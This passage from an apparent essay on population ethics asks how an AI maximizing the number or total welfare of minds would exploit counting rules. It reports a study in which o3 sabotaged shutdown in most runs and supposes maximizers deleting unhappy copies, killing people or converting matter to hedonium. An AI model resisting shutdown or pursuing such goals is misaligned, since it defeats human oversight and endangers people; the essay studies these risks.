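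If one AI carries a whole pattern and has a well-being of 50, the score is 50. With a thousand identical copies, each has a connectedness of 1/1,000, so the score is still 50. Hendrycks compares deleting the extra copies to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which would leave the play intact. As copies acquire different memories, deleting them becomes a more serious loss.

The formula also limits how much a crowd of newcomers can add. Imagine a community of 1,000 people, each with a well-being of 100, and a million newcomers, each with a well-being of 1. Suppose the newcomers share only general features with the community, such as its language, and these make up 20 percent of its pattern. The newcomers together add about 0.2 to the score, and even an infinite number could add no more. They also take most of the credit for the shared features away from the original members.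 The community's score therefore falls from 100 to about 80.2, so an AI maximizing it would not create the newcomers.

This would stop an AI from raising its score with sheer numbers, but it creates other problems. As long as someone carries every piece of the pattern, the connectedness values add up to 1, which makes the score a weighted average of well-being. Suppose two copies carry the same information, one with a well-being of 10 and the other with 2. Their score is 6. Deleting the unhappier copy raises it to 10, so the AI has a reason to delete anyone unhappy if someone happier also carries their information.

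The penalty also applies to pain, so a thousand identical copies in agony would lower the score no more than a single one. Bostrom's argument for Duplication was meant to rule out this result. Hendrycks does not claim to have found the final formula for connectedness, and notes that eigenism does not have to include a penalty for redundancy. The formula measures how much others matter from the standpoint of a particular pattern, not how many minds exist.

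### Counting over time

Kent sees no good reason to care whether equally good emulated lives run one after another or all at once, as long as each runs to its end. The difference may matter a lot for a population-count goal, because a thousand lives running at once give a count of 1,000 at that moment, while the same lives running one after another on one computer never give a count above one.

Suppose a machine can run one emulation at normal speed, and the AI has 1,000 machine-years. That is enough for 12.5 lives of 80 years or 365,000 lives of one day. If the goal counts everyone who ever lives, the one-day lives score 29,200 times as much. A minimum lifespan would reduce this advantage, and counting years of life instead of lives would remove it, since both plans provide 1,000 years. But a year of a minimal mind's life would then count as much as a year of anyone else's, so the AI would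 still prefer minds that use few resources.

A goal that counts the people alive at one time has different weaknesses. If it names a date, the AI could store energy for years, run as many minds as possible on that date, and let them all stop the next day. The AI could also slow the minds down or pause them, as described earlier.

| Counting rule | Response that uses the fewest resources |
|---|---|
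| Every running instance | Run exact copies of the least demanding mind |
| Only distinct minds | Change a trivial detail in each copy |
| Minds weighted by distance | Add meaningless differences that the measure detects |
| Everyone who ever lives | Run very short lives |
| Everyone alive at one time | Slow the minds down or pause them |

Combining rules would close some of these gaps. For example, programmers could require each mind to be distinct and to live for 80 years at normal speed. The AI would then have to run longer lives, but it could still make them nearly identical and very meagre.

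### Counting the AI systems that already exist

Nobody has settled how to count today's AI systems either. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's home internet connection. The copies work with systems from several other companies, and one of the AIs connects the home to a defence contractor's network without permission. Arbel et al. ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

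They suggest grouping AI systems by their goals, because a legal penalty can influence an agent only if it affects something the agent is trying to achieve. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied whenever either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one will not deter the pair, and the law should treat them as a single agent.

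This way of counting makes sense for deciding who is responsible, but it may be wrong for welfare. Eighteen copies with the same goal would be one agent by this standard. Duplication implies that if they were conscious and in pain, there would be eighteen painful experiences.

Goals are also hard to observe, because two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described the computer as holding their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies, but the models may have been responding to a more dramatic prompt.

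To avoid settling these questions, they propose a new legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and be liable for damages. Its AI managers would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so each corporation might act like a single agent. These corporations could help courts, but counting them would be a poor basis for a population-count goal, since an AI might raise its score by registering more.

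In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of a language model system would be the mind, if there is one. One candidate is the model itself, meaning its design and the numbers it learned in training. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this partly because a model is abstract and doesn't change during a conversation. Another candidate is the hardware running the model. But one reply may come from a server in New York and the next reply in the same conversation from one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once.

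For that reason, many philosophers favor counting virtual instances. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the hardware is. A conversation that switches from one model to another contains two virtual instances. Chalmers prefers to count the whole conversation as one individual, which he calls a thread.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation in the way a mind would. A language model produces text in small steps and runs its whole network at each step. According to Birch, little connects these steps except the transcript and the use of the same or similar models. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results and draws on them later. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st piece of text in a conversation, it has 64,000 channels to the earlier pieces, each carrying 128 numbers.

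A sceptic could answer that the system can always recalculate these stored results from the transcript, so they may only save time. But Beckmann and Butlin showed that the stored results affect what a model does. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had begun to present itself as conscious and edited the stored results without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?", the model described itself as a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten with the original results, and as a language model ten times out of ten with the edited ones. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one fairly small model.

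The edit changed the model's persona, the stable character whose values and traits shape its replies. Beckmann and Butlin think personas may provide a better way to count minds. On one version, a conversation contains a new mind whenever the persona changes. On another, each of a model's personas is a single mind, present in every conversation where that persona is active. They consider both views serious alternatives to counting virtual instances, and accept that there may be no single right answer.

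An example shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose a company runs two models on 2,000 servers, each running one model. The models take part in a million conversations of 1,000 steps each. A tenth of the conversations switch once from one model to the other. Another 10,000 change persona once, and both models use the same two personas.

| What counts as one mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
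| A model | 2 |
| A persona of a model | 4 |
| A server running a model | 2,000 |
| A whole conversation | 1,000,000 |
| One model's part of a conversation | 1,100,000 |
| A part with the same model and persona throughout | 1,110,000 |
| A single processing step | 1,000,000,000 |

An AI with a population-count goal could exploit most of these rules without improving anything. If each conversation counted, it could have models talk to themselves. If each change of persona counted, it could repeatedly switch them between two characters.

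The choice also affects forecasts. *Futures with Digital Minds*, the survey of experts described earlier, did not set a rule for telling one digital mind from another. Two participants could therefore agree about future hardware, software and consciousness and still forecast very different numbers of minds.

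## Adding up happiness instead of heads: hedonium and the repugnant conclusion

All of these counting rules ignore how well each mind's life goes. To take that into account, someone could tell the AI to maximize total welfare instead of the number of minds. This goal follows the total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their members' welfare. The AI would then look for the kind of mind that has the most welfare per unit of resources, which may not be the kind that needs the fewest resources.

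Let w(x) be the welfare of being x, and let r be the highest ratio of welfare to cost, w(x) / c(x), among all the designs the AI could build. No being can then have more welfare than r × c(x). Adding up a whole population that fits within the budget R gives

Σ w(x) ≤ r × Σ c(x) ≤ r × R

If the highest ratio is above zero and copies add to the total, the AI reaches this limit, apart from any small remainder, by spending its whole budget on the design with that ratio. For the three invented minds in the earlier example, a budget of 1,000,000 units gives these totals.

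| Kind of mind | Welfare of each | Welfare per unit of budget | Number the budget buys | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full emulation | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| B, stripped emulation | 2 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| C, minimal experiencer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

The AI makes C again, but now a change in welfare can reverse the result. If C's welfare were 0.001, a million copies would have a total welfare of 1,000, and the AI would make stripped emulations instead. If engineers raised A's welfare from 100 to 600, a thousand full emulations would have a total of 600,000, and the AI would make those. If it counted heads, the AI would make C in all three cases.

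Adding up welfare could also be much better for biological humans than counting heads. Suppose that it takes 1,000 units of resources to keep a person alive with a welfare of 1, and another 200 to raise their welfare to 100. A million units could then support 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 or 833 people with a welfare of 100. A head count favours the first option, while the total view favours the second because it produces a total welfare of 83,300 rather than 1,000. Once someone is alive, a good life may not take many more resources than a bad one, and the total view gives the AI a reason to provide the good one.

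### Many small minds or a few giant ones

Shulman and Bostrom consider minds of every size, from an insect or even a thermostat up to a superintelligence with more computing power than all humans alive today. They ask whether welfare grows faster or slower than the resources a mind uses. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would give the largest total welfare, but if it grows faster, the AI should put all its resources into a few very large ones.

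A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose a mind that uses c units has a welfare of cᵃ, for some fixed number a. The budget R makes R / c such minds, so their total welfare is

(R / c) × cᵃ = R × cᵃ⁻¹

Suppose a fixed budget is divided equally among minds, and each mind's welfare is the number of units it uses raised to the power a. Total welfare rises as the minds get smaller if a is less than 1, and as they get larger if a is greater than 1. For example, with a budget of 10,000 units and a = ½, one mind that uses the whole budget has a welfare of 100, while 10,000 one-unit minds have a total of 10,000. With a = 2, the single mind has a welfare of 100,000,000, and the small minds still have a total of 10,000.

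Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a somewhat unlikely coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. That would require a threshold or a bend in the relationship between a mind's size and its well-being near our size, although theories that define well-being in terms of human nature might imply one. A fixed cost per mind could also favour a middling size. If a mind that uses c units of resources has welfare √c and needs another f units for its surroundings, R units produce a total welfare of R × √c / (c + f), which is highest when c = f. An AI would then make human-sized minds if the surroundings happened to need about as much as a human mind does.

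Even so, the AI might not give them human brains. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem as aware as anyone else and have the same moral status.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" uses the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Robert Nozick described a similar being, the utility monster, which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would apparently require sacrificing everyone to it. A giant super-beneficiary is the opposite extreme from a minimal mind. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human lives. It is easier to imagine millions of times as many people, which may be why discussions of the total view usually involve large populations.

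Shulman and Bostrom argue that minds with extremely good lives are possible too. A few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having children, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter affects those chances as much per second. Natural selection therefore favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures are as rewarding as the worst torments are unpleasant, and possibly more so.

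Which minds produce welfare most efficiently also depends on what welfare is. If it consists of satisfied preferences, the AI could make minds whose only desire is trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers don't count preferences they consider unreasonable, and they would probably exclude this one. But the AI could instead give its minds ordinary human desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy those desires in virtual reality.

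### Hedonium and dolorium

If welfare is pleasure, hedonium is the arrangement of matter that produces welfare most efficiently. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He also coined "dolorium" for computing hardware optimized to produce the most pain per unit of energy. Some writers use "utilitronium" more broadly, for matter optimized to produce whatever has value. If only satisfied preferences have value, utilitronium could be full of minds that want fourteen stars.

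Shulman argued that if a civilization spread through the galaxy and spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium or dolorium, all human and animal life on Earth would be negligible in the total. The net amount of pleasure would be approximately

(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

where H is the pleasure hedonium produces per unit of energy and D is the pain dolorium produces. Shulman's default assumption was that H equals D. A civilization that spent 51 joules on hedonium for every 49 it spent on dolorium would then come out slightly ahead.

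One commenter doubted the symmetry, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy and stimulating a nerve can easily cause terrible pain. Shulman replied that although evolution had linked pain to injury in animals, engineers would not have to copy the link. Knutsson objects that the comparison leaves out the cost of making the hardware. Even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain run equally efficiently, the hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build.

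Knutsson's point applies to any maximizer with limited resources. The design that produces the most pleasure per joule might need rare materials or years of manufacturing, in which case the AI would produce more total pleasure with a less efficient design that it could make in larger numbers.

Another commenter worried that goals involving hedonium would make dolorium more likely. If powerful groups cared only about pleasure and pain, rivals could extort resources from them by threatening to create enormous amounts of pain. An AI that only counted minds would be harder to blackmail in this way because pain would not change its count, although a rival could still threaten to destroy the minds.

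### Whether hedonium would be good

The case for hedonium begins with the fairly modest claim that pleasure is good for whoever feels it. Pummer (2017) defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for individuals in itself. Pluralists think other things are also good in themselves, but most of them accept that pleasure is. A universe of hedonium would therefore contain an immense amount of something that hedonists and most pluralists consider good.

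Our experience may also be a poor guide to how good pleasure could be. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, and people get bored or build up a tolerance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss a life of perfect bliss just because drugs and pornography, the nearest things we have, are shallow. Someone could instead walk through the woods at sunrise, feeling the joy of a first child's birth together with Einstein's excitement at first glimpsing relativity. The person in this attractive picture still has a body, a forest to walk in and presumably a past. An AI making hedonium would remove all of these unless they produced enough extra pleasure to justify the resources they used.

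Supporters can also point to how much is at stake. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) discusses a "utilitronium shockwave", in which the conversion of matter spreads through space until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the remaining matter out of reach. The shockwave may be a very long way off, but a utilitarian who weighs future and present pleasure equally cannot dismiss it for that reason.

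Pluralists can object that hedonium, like the bliss loop, leaves out most of what makes a life worth having. One missing good is friendship, which takes computing power. If a thousand minds all know one another, each needs some representation of the other 999, for a total of 999,000 representations, whereas solitary minds need none. An AI that maximized total pleasure would let its minds meet only if company gave them enough pleasure to justify the extra computation.

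An AI that also counted friendship and achievement might still not produce anything like human life. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and that engineers could reassemble these parts as efficiently as possible. They also describe digital "super-achievers" who pursue ever more elaborate projects without getting tired or distracted. These minds would have far richer lives than a bliss loop. But they might be as strange to us as hedonium, and the AI would still have no reason to keep the people who already exist.

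In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects that an AI that converted the universe to hedonium would kill everyone, because simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. He would prefer to set aside a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, and let the AI convert the rest. The AI could still turn a hundred billion galaxies into hedonium, and humans and other animals could flourish in ours for billions of years. Bostrom considers this preference compatible with giving morality great weight.

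Olle Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argues that the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the pleasure in other galaxies should make no difference to whether it is right. Choosing the preserve might mean giving up 10⁴⁵ extremely happy beings for the sake of 10²⁴ who merely thrive. On the hedonistic theory Bostrom is discussing, that would be far worse than anything anyone has ever done. He compares dismissing the loss as a small fraction of the total to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. Häggström admits that he would also be inclined to choose the preserve.

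The objection works against anyone who is certain that the total view is true. Shulman and Bostrom give a better defence of the compromise, based on uncertainty and disagreement. They consider giving 99.99 percent of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, since even 0.01 percent of future wealth would be many times what we have now. Someone who doesn't know which view is right, or who has to reach an agreement with people who hold a different view, could reasonably accept this split.

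Hedonium might also feel nothing, since pleasure may need some of the faculties that an AI leaves out to save resources. Bostrom worries that an AI with a mistaken definition of pleasure could fill the universe with worthless computation. It would then report an enormous total when the real total was zero. Adding up welfare therefore still needs a reliable test that both detects experiences and measures how good each one is.

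Maximising total happiness can also lead to an empty universe. Häggström imagines an AI that discovers that every possible sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, whatever people say about their own happiness. The highest possible total would then be zero, so the AI would try to kill every sentient being. The possibility of hedonium makes this less likely, because a single being with more pleasure than pain would bring the total above zero.

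### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which considers a population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. On the total view and others like it, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. If the ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, their total is one trillion. Any population of more than a trillion people with a welfare of 1 has a larger total, so the total view ranks it higher. Parfit found this conclusion repugnant and looked for a theory that would avoid it.

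The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had described a similar case in the 1920s, using one long life in place of many people. He imagined a life like an oyster's, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. If value adds up over time, this life would eventually be worth more than an excellent human life of any fixed length. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this repugnant but thought they would be wrong to reject it.

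*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) shows how a series of attractive choices can lead to Parfit's result. One population has a million people with a million units of pleasure each. A second has two million people with 999,999 units each, and many people would prefer it because twice as many people enjoy nearly the same amount of pleasure. The next has four million people with 999,998 units each, and the series continues until everyone has a single unit. By then the population has doubled 999,999 times, and its size takes more than 301,000 digits to write out.

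The observable universe could not hold that many people, since it has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Parfit's argument doesn't need a feasible population, because it concerns what would be better and assumes no limit on resources. An AI, however, can choose only among populations it can make. The total view leads it to create enormous numbers of drab lives only if those lives have more welfare per unit of resources than anything else it could build. That was not true in the earlier example, where the people could have good lives for 20 percent more resources.

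Minimal minds also differ from the people in Parfit's large population, who may have almost nothing to enjoy, or pleasures that barely outweigh their pains. A minimal mind might be in ecstasy for its whole existence and still have little total happiness, because it is tiny or lasts only a few minutes. Some people who would hate to live in Parfit's world may not think these minds are badly off. They would have to object instead to what the minds lack or to the loss of the people the minds replaced.

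A head count is cruder than the total view in both settings. Under the total view, a loss of quality is justified only when the larger numbers more than make up for it, but under a head count, one extra life is enough to justify it.

### Insects, flies and computers

Sebo applies the same reasoning to different species. If we had to choose between a small human population and a huge ant population, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, classical utilitarianism would favour the ants, other things being equal. He calls this the rebugnant conclusion. Sebo assumes that an average human has a greater capacity for welfare than an average ant, because animals with larger brains and longer lives generally do. A large enough ant population could still have more total welfare than the humans, and a large enough population of microbes or AI systems could have more than the ants.

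*Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, discusses a minimal mind of this kind, the yayfly from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*. It is a genetically modified gnat that hatches already pregnant, lays its eggs and then flies towards the horizon for a few hours in overwhelming joy. It has no mouth or gut and cannot avoid predators, because its designer cut those functions to make room for more pleasure. One character proposes modelling a yayfly on a computer and enormously increasing its pleasure, and Schwitzgebel points out that this would be hedonium.

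Schwitzgebel then works out the expected value of breeding them. Suppose that the resources needed to sustain one human for a day could produce 100 million yayflies, and that each fly, if sentient, gets one millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. Suppose also that there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that yayflies are sentient and that a human life lasts 100,000 days. Using the resources for yayflies instead of one human life has an expected value, in human lifetimes of pleasure, of

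1/1,000 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000

Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, which seems to be a slip, but either figure is far above one. On these assumptions, the flies have the higher expected value if their chance of being sentient is greater than 1 in 10 million. Sebo calls the general problem Pascal's bugging, after a puzzle about whether a tiny chance of a vast reward should determine what we do. Maximizing expected welfare leads to this problem just as maximizing an expected count does.

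Schwitzgebel invites readers who dislike the conclusion to consider that classical utilitarianism might be false. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) argues that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity should have a much lower priority than it does now. It acknowledges that people could find this result absurd enough to justify rejecting the principles.

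Rejecting classical utilitarianism may not be enough to avoid this problem. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post argued that it also arises for anyone who thinks that pleasure is good for whoever has it and that more welfare is always better. Another commenter suggested looking at views that limit how far small benefits can add up, so that no number of faint pleasures could outweigh one much larger good. If C's faint pleasures fell below the limit, an AI following such a view would not make C in place of A, however many Cs its budget allowed. But whoever wrote the AI's goal would have to specify how small a benefit must be to stop adding up.

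Sebo accepts the conclusion in theory but expects some of its consequences to disappear in practice. We know little about how to make insects' lives better, and humans will probably determine how many sentient beings exist in the distant future and how well they live. Looking after humans for now might therefore be the best way to help insects later. This reason for looking after humans would no longer apply if an AI could make and run minimal minds without our help.

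### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers think Parfit's result is true and not really repugnant. One argument for it takes two steps that look like improvements. It starts with 1,000 people who each have a welfare of 100. The first step raises them all to 101 and adds 99,000 new people with a welfare of 1 each. Nobody loses anything, and the new people have lives worth living. The second step gives all 100,000 people a welfare of 3, which raises the total from 200,000 to 300,000 and removes the inequality. If each step is an improvement, 100,000 people at 3 are better than 1,000 at 100, and repeating the steps leads towards lives barely worth living.

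Parfit treated an argument much like this as a paradox, but Michael Huemer uses one to defend the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the steps or deny that two improvements in a row must add up to an improvement. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have defended the second option. A maximizer would have trouble using such a ranking as its goal, because if A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, there may be no best outcome for it to choose.

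Torbjörn Tännsjö also accepts the conclusion. He argues that many ordinary lives, including fairly privileged ones, are not far above the level at which life stops being worth living. If he is right, the huge population would live roughly as many of us do, and the outcome seems much less dreadful. This defence doesn't extend easily to minimal minds, because even a drab human life in which pleasure only just outweighed pain would still have meals, conversations and a childhood.

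Our intuitions about these cases may also be unreliable. Sebo mentions self-interest, bias towards our own species and the status quo, and insensitivity to large numbers. A trillion lives feels much like a billion, so we may not appreciate how much good a very large population contains. Insensitivity to large numbers is a weaker explanation in the A/B/C example, where the choice is between 1,000 full emulations and a million minimal experiencers. A million is roughly the population of a large city, and many people would presumably still prefer the full emulations.

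*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and populations with higher average welfare. Their concern for the average even led them to favour adding suffering people to a world where the existing people suffered more, since this raised the average. Participants who were prompted to reflect had a stronger preference for the higher total. These results give some support to people who distrust the first reaction, although the participants were comparing human populations and may have felt differently about tiny digital minds.

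In 2021 a large group of philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö, Sebo, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, published a joint statement in *Utilitas* agreeing that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Signing it did not mean endorsing the total view, and a theory can be a reasonable candidate for the truth without being a safe goal for a powerful AI. An AI maximizing total welfare would act on that view's most extreme implications, using whatever measure of welfare its programmers had been able to specify.

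### The average view

The average view ranks populations by welfare per life, so adding lives does not in itself improve a population's ranking. A thousand full emulations have an average welfare of 100, compared with 2 for the stripped emulations and 0.5 for the minimal experiencers. An AI that maximized the average would therefore choose full emulations. But one full emulation also has an average of 100, so the AI would rank one equally with 1,000. If it found a way to turn more resources into more welfare for a single mind, it would put the whole budget into that mind.

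Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create any number of additional people with a welfare of 1.5. Creating more people is better on the total view if there are enough of them, but helping the existing people is always better on the average view, because no number of newcomers can raise the average above 1.5.

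The average view can also have harsh implications. An AI could raise the average by painlessly killing everyone below it, unless the average included everyone who has ever lived and counted the years of life they lost. It could also raise the average in a world where everyone has a welfare of −10 by adding people with a welfare of −5, as some of Caviola's participants recommended. If everyone has a welfare of 100, adding a person with a welfare of 99 makes the world worse on this view, even though the newcomer would have an excellent life and harm nobody.

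Variable-value views try to combine the two approaches. The simplest version multiplies the average by a function g of the population's size n:

V = average welfare × g(n)

The function g rises with n but levels off toward a maximum, so additional people matter a lot in a small population and hardly at all in a huge one. One choice is g(n) = n / (n + K), where K is fixed. The value of a population is then its total welfare divided by n + K. If K is 1,000, the full emulations in the example score 50, the stripped ones about 2 and the minimal experiencers about 0.5. If K is 1,000,000, the order reverses, and the scores are about 0.10, 0.18 and 0.25. An AI following this view would avoid making minimal minds only if additional lives start to lose value early enough.

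### Beings the AI cannot affect

If the average view covers every being who ever lives, it includes animals that died millions of years ago and perhaps aliens in distant galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas use the term "background population" for all the beings whose existence doesn't depend on what we do. They prove that when this population is large enough, the average view ranks our options almost the same way as a view that adds up a score for each life.

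Suppose an AI can add a population X to a background population Z. The addition changes the average by

(average of X − average of Z) × |X| / (|X| + |Z|)

where |X| and |Z| are the sizes of the two populations. If Z is much larger than any population the AI could add, the denominator is practically the same for every option. The AI then gets the best average by choosing the largest value of (average of X − average of Z) × |X|. This is the sum of how far each new life exceeds the background average. The background average has become a critical level, the welfare a new life must exceed before adding it makes the outcome better.

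If the background average is zero, the critical level is also zero, and the average view behaves like the total view. In the A/B/C example, the AI prefers the 1,000 full emulations as long as the background has fewer than 98,000 beings. Between 98,000 and 500,000, it prefers the stripped emulations. Above 500,000, it makes a million minimal experiencers. With a background of one million, the minimal experiencers would raise the average to 0.25, while the full emulations would raise it only to about 0.1.

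The real background population is probably far larger than that. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas make a deliberately low estimate for other mammals. They assume that 100 billion were alive at any time during the past 66 million years and that a tenth died and were replaced each year, which gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰. Many of these animals had very short lives, so their average welfare might be close to zero, possibly slightly below it.

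Variable-value views have the same implication when the background population is large enough. Tarsney and Thomas call the result Repugnant Addition. For any excellent population, there is some background against which, on the average view, it is better to add a larger population of lives barely worth living instead. If the background average is below zero, it can even be better on the average view to add a large population of lives that are worse than nothing, as long as they are above that average.

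If the background average were 1 instead of zero, adding minimal experiencers with a welfare of 0.5 would make the world worse. The AI would then choose between A and B. Their sums above the critical level are 99,000 and 100,000, and B would be slightly better once the background had more than 9.8 million beings. Nobody knows the true average. Tarsney and Thomas consider it possible that advanced alien civilizations make up most of the background, and the average could then be very high or very low.

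This effect would not apply to a sufficiently powerful AI, because the minds it could make would outnumber the background. Each threshold in the example would grow in proportion to the AI's budget. Against a background of 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates with an average welfare of zero, the average view would favour minimal experiencers only while the AI could make fewer than 10²¹ of them. It would favour full emulations again once the AI could make more than about 5 × 10¹⁸ emulations. Tarsney and Thomas cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilization spread across the stars could support at least 10⁵² simulated human lives. An AI with those resources would make full emulations, unless the background was also astronomically large.

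Programmers could tell the AI to average only over the part of the future it can affect and to ignore all other beings. Tarsney and Thomas object that two agents with this goal could interfere with each other even if they had the same values and information. In their example, the first agent creates either a person with a welfare of 0, who will be dead when the second agent chooses, or a person with a welfare of −1, who will still be alive. The second agent then creates either three people with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6.

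If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second ignores that person and adds one person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If the first creates the person at −1, the second prefers to add three people at 5, and the average is 3.5. The first agent therefore chooses the worse life to influence the second, although both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

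Programmers could instead give simple animals less weight in the average. Tarsney and Thomas try weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, treating every non-human mammal as a mouse. That still leaves a background population equivalent to about 2.3 × 10¹³ humans, thousands of times the number alive today. The same weighting would presumably apply to minimal minds, so a million of them would no longer count as a million lives in the average.

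Tarsney and Thomas end with a case in which one group creates minimal minds to change another group's decisions. Everyone in our galaxy accepts the average view, and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total view. The two galaxies can exchange messages but cannot otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans breed quintillions of tiny, short-lived animals with bland experiences and send us proof. The animals bring the background average closer to zero, so we start acting almost as if we accepted the total view. This might not work if the background is already so large that the Andromedans could hardly change its average.

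## Setting a minimum for a life that counts

A maximizer makes minimal minds because each one adds something to its score, however little. Programmers could respond by setting a minimum level of welfare, using either a filter or a critical level. With a filter, the AI ignores lives below the minimum and counts the rest in full. With a critical level, it subtracts a fixed amount from the welfare of every life and adds up the results.

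### Filters and critical levels

In the earlier example, the AI has a budget of 1,000,000 units. A full emulation (A) uses 1,000 units and has a welfare of 100, a stripped emulation (B) uses 10 and has 2, and a minimal experiencer (C) uses 1 and has 0.5. Suppose the AI counts heads but ignores anyone with a welfare below 1.5. This excludes C but not B, so the AI makes 100,000 stripped emulations. It would make the same choice if it added up the welfare of everyone who meets the minimum. To exclude B, the programmers would have to set the minimum above 2.

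This filter also ignores suffering. A mind with welfare of −100 is below the line, so it scores zero, and the AI has no reason to relieve its pain or to avoid making more minds like it. The programmers could count negative welfare in full and ignore only welfare between zero and the line. The AI would then have a reason to prevent suffering, but it would still have no reason to raise someone's welfare from 0.1 to 1.4.

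Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, defend critical levels. In the simplest version, the value of a population is

V = Σ (w(x) − α)

where w(x) is the welfare of being x over its whole life and α is the critical level. If α is zero, this is the total view. The table shows the totals for each way of spending the budget.

| Kind of mind | Number | Total with α = 0 | Total with α = 1 | Total with α = 1.5 |
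|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full emulation | 1,000 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 98,500 |
| B, stripped emulation | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| C, minimal experiencer | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | −500,000 | −1,000,000 |

At a critical level of 1, the AI still makes stripped emulations, by a narrow margin, but above about 1.01 it makes full ones. The AI subtracts the level once for each life, so at 1.5 it takes 1,500 off the total for full emulations and 150,000 off the total for stripped ones. The subtraction has much the same effect as a fixed resource requirement for each being.

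Small errors in measuring welfare could reverse the choice. If the AI overestimated the welfare of stripped emulations by half a unit, their total at a critical level of 1.5 would double to 100,000, and it would make them instead of full emulations. The same error about full emulations would change their total by only 500. The choice would also change if the AI found a version of C that had a welfare of 1.6 and still used one unit of resources, because a million copies would have a total of 100,000, more than the full emulations' total.

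Concern for the worst off can also favour smaller minds. Blackorby and colleagues transform welfare before adding it up, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. If the AI took the square root of each life's welfare and of the critical level, then with a critical level of 1.5 the totals would be about 8,800 for the full emulations and 18,900 for the stripped ones. The AI would go back to making B because the transformation shrinks the advantage of a very good life.

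A positive critical level counts against creating people whose lifetime welfare would be below it, but Blackorby and colleagues explain why it does not recommend killing such people once they exist. Suppose the level is 2 and two people are alive, with lifetime welfares of 4 and 1. The total is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If killing the second person reduced their lifetime welfare to zero, the total would fall to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0, because someone who has lived is still counted. If the second person did not exist yet, creating them would lower the total from 2 to 1.

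This protection depends on counting whole lives. An AI that counted only the people alive at a given moment could raise the total from 1 to 2 by killing the second person. An AI that counts whole lives might still kill someone to free resources for a new life, if the new life would add more to the total than the rest of the old one would.

### The sadistic conclusion

At a critical level of 1, each minimal experiencer lowers the total by 0.5, although its life contains slightly more good than bad. Adding 1,000 of them lowers the total by 500, while adding one person in misery, with a welfare of −100, lowers it by 101. The formula therefore ranks adding the miserable person above adding 1,000 minimal experiencers, and the same holds for as few as 203.

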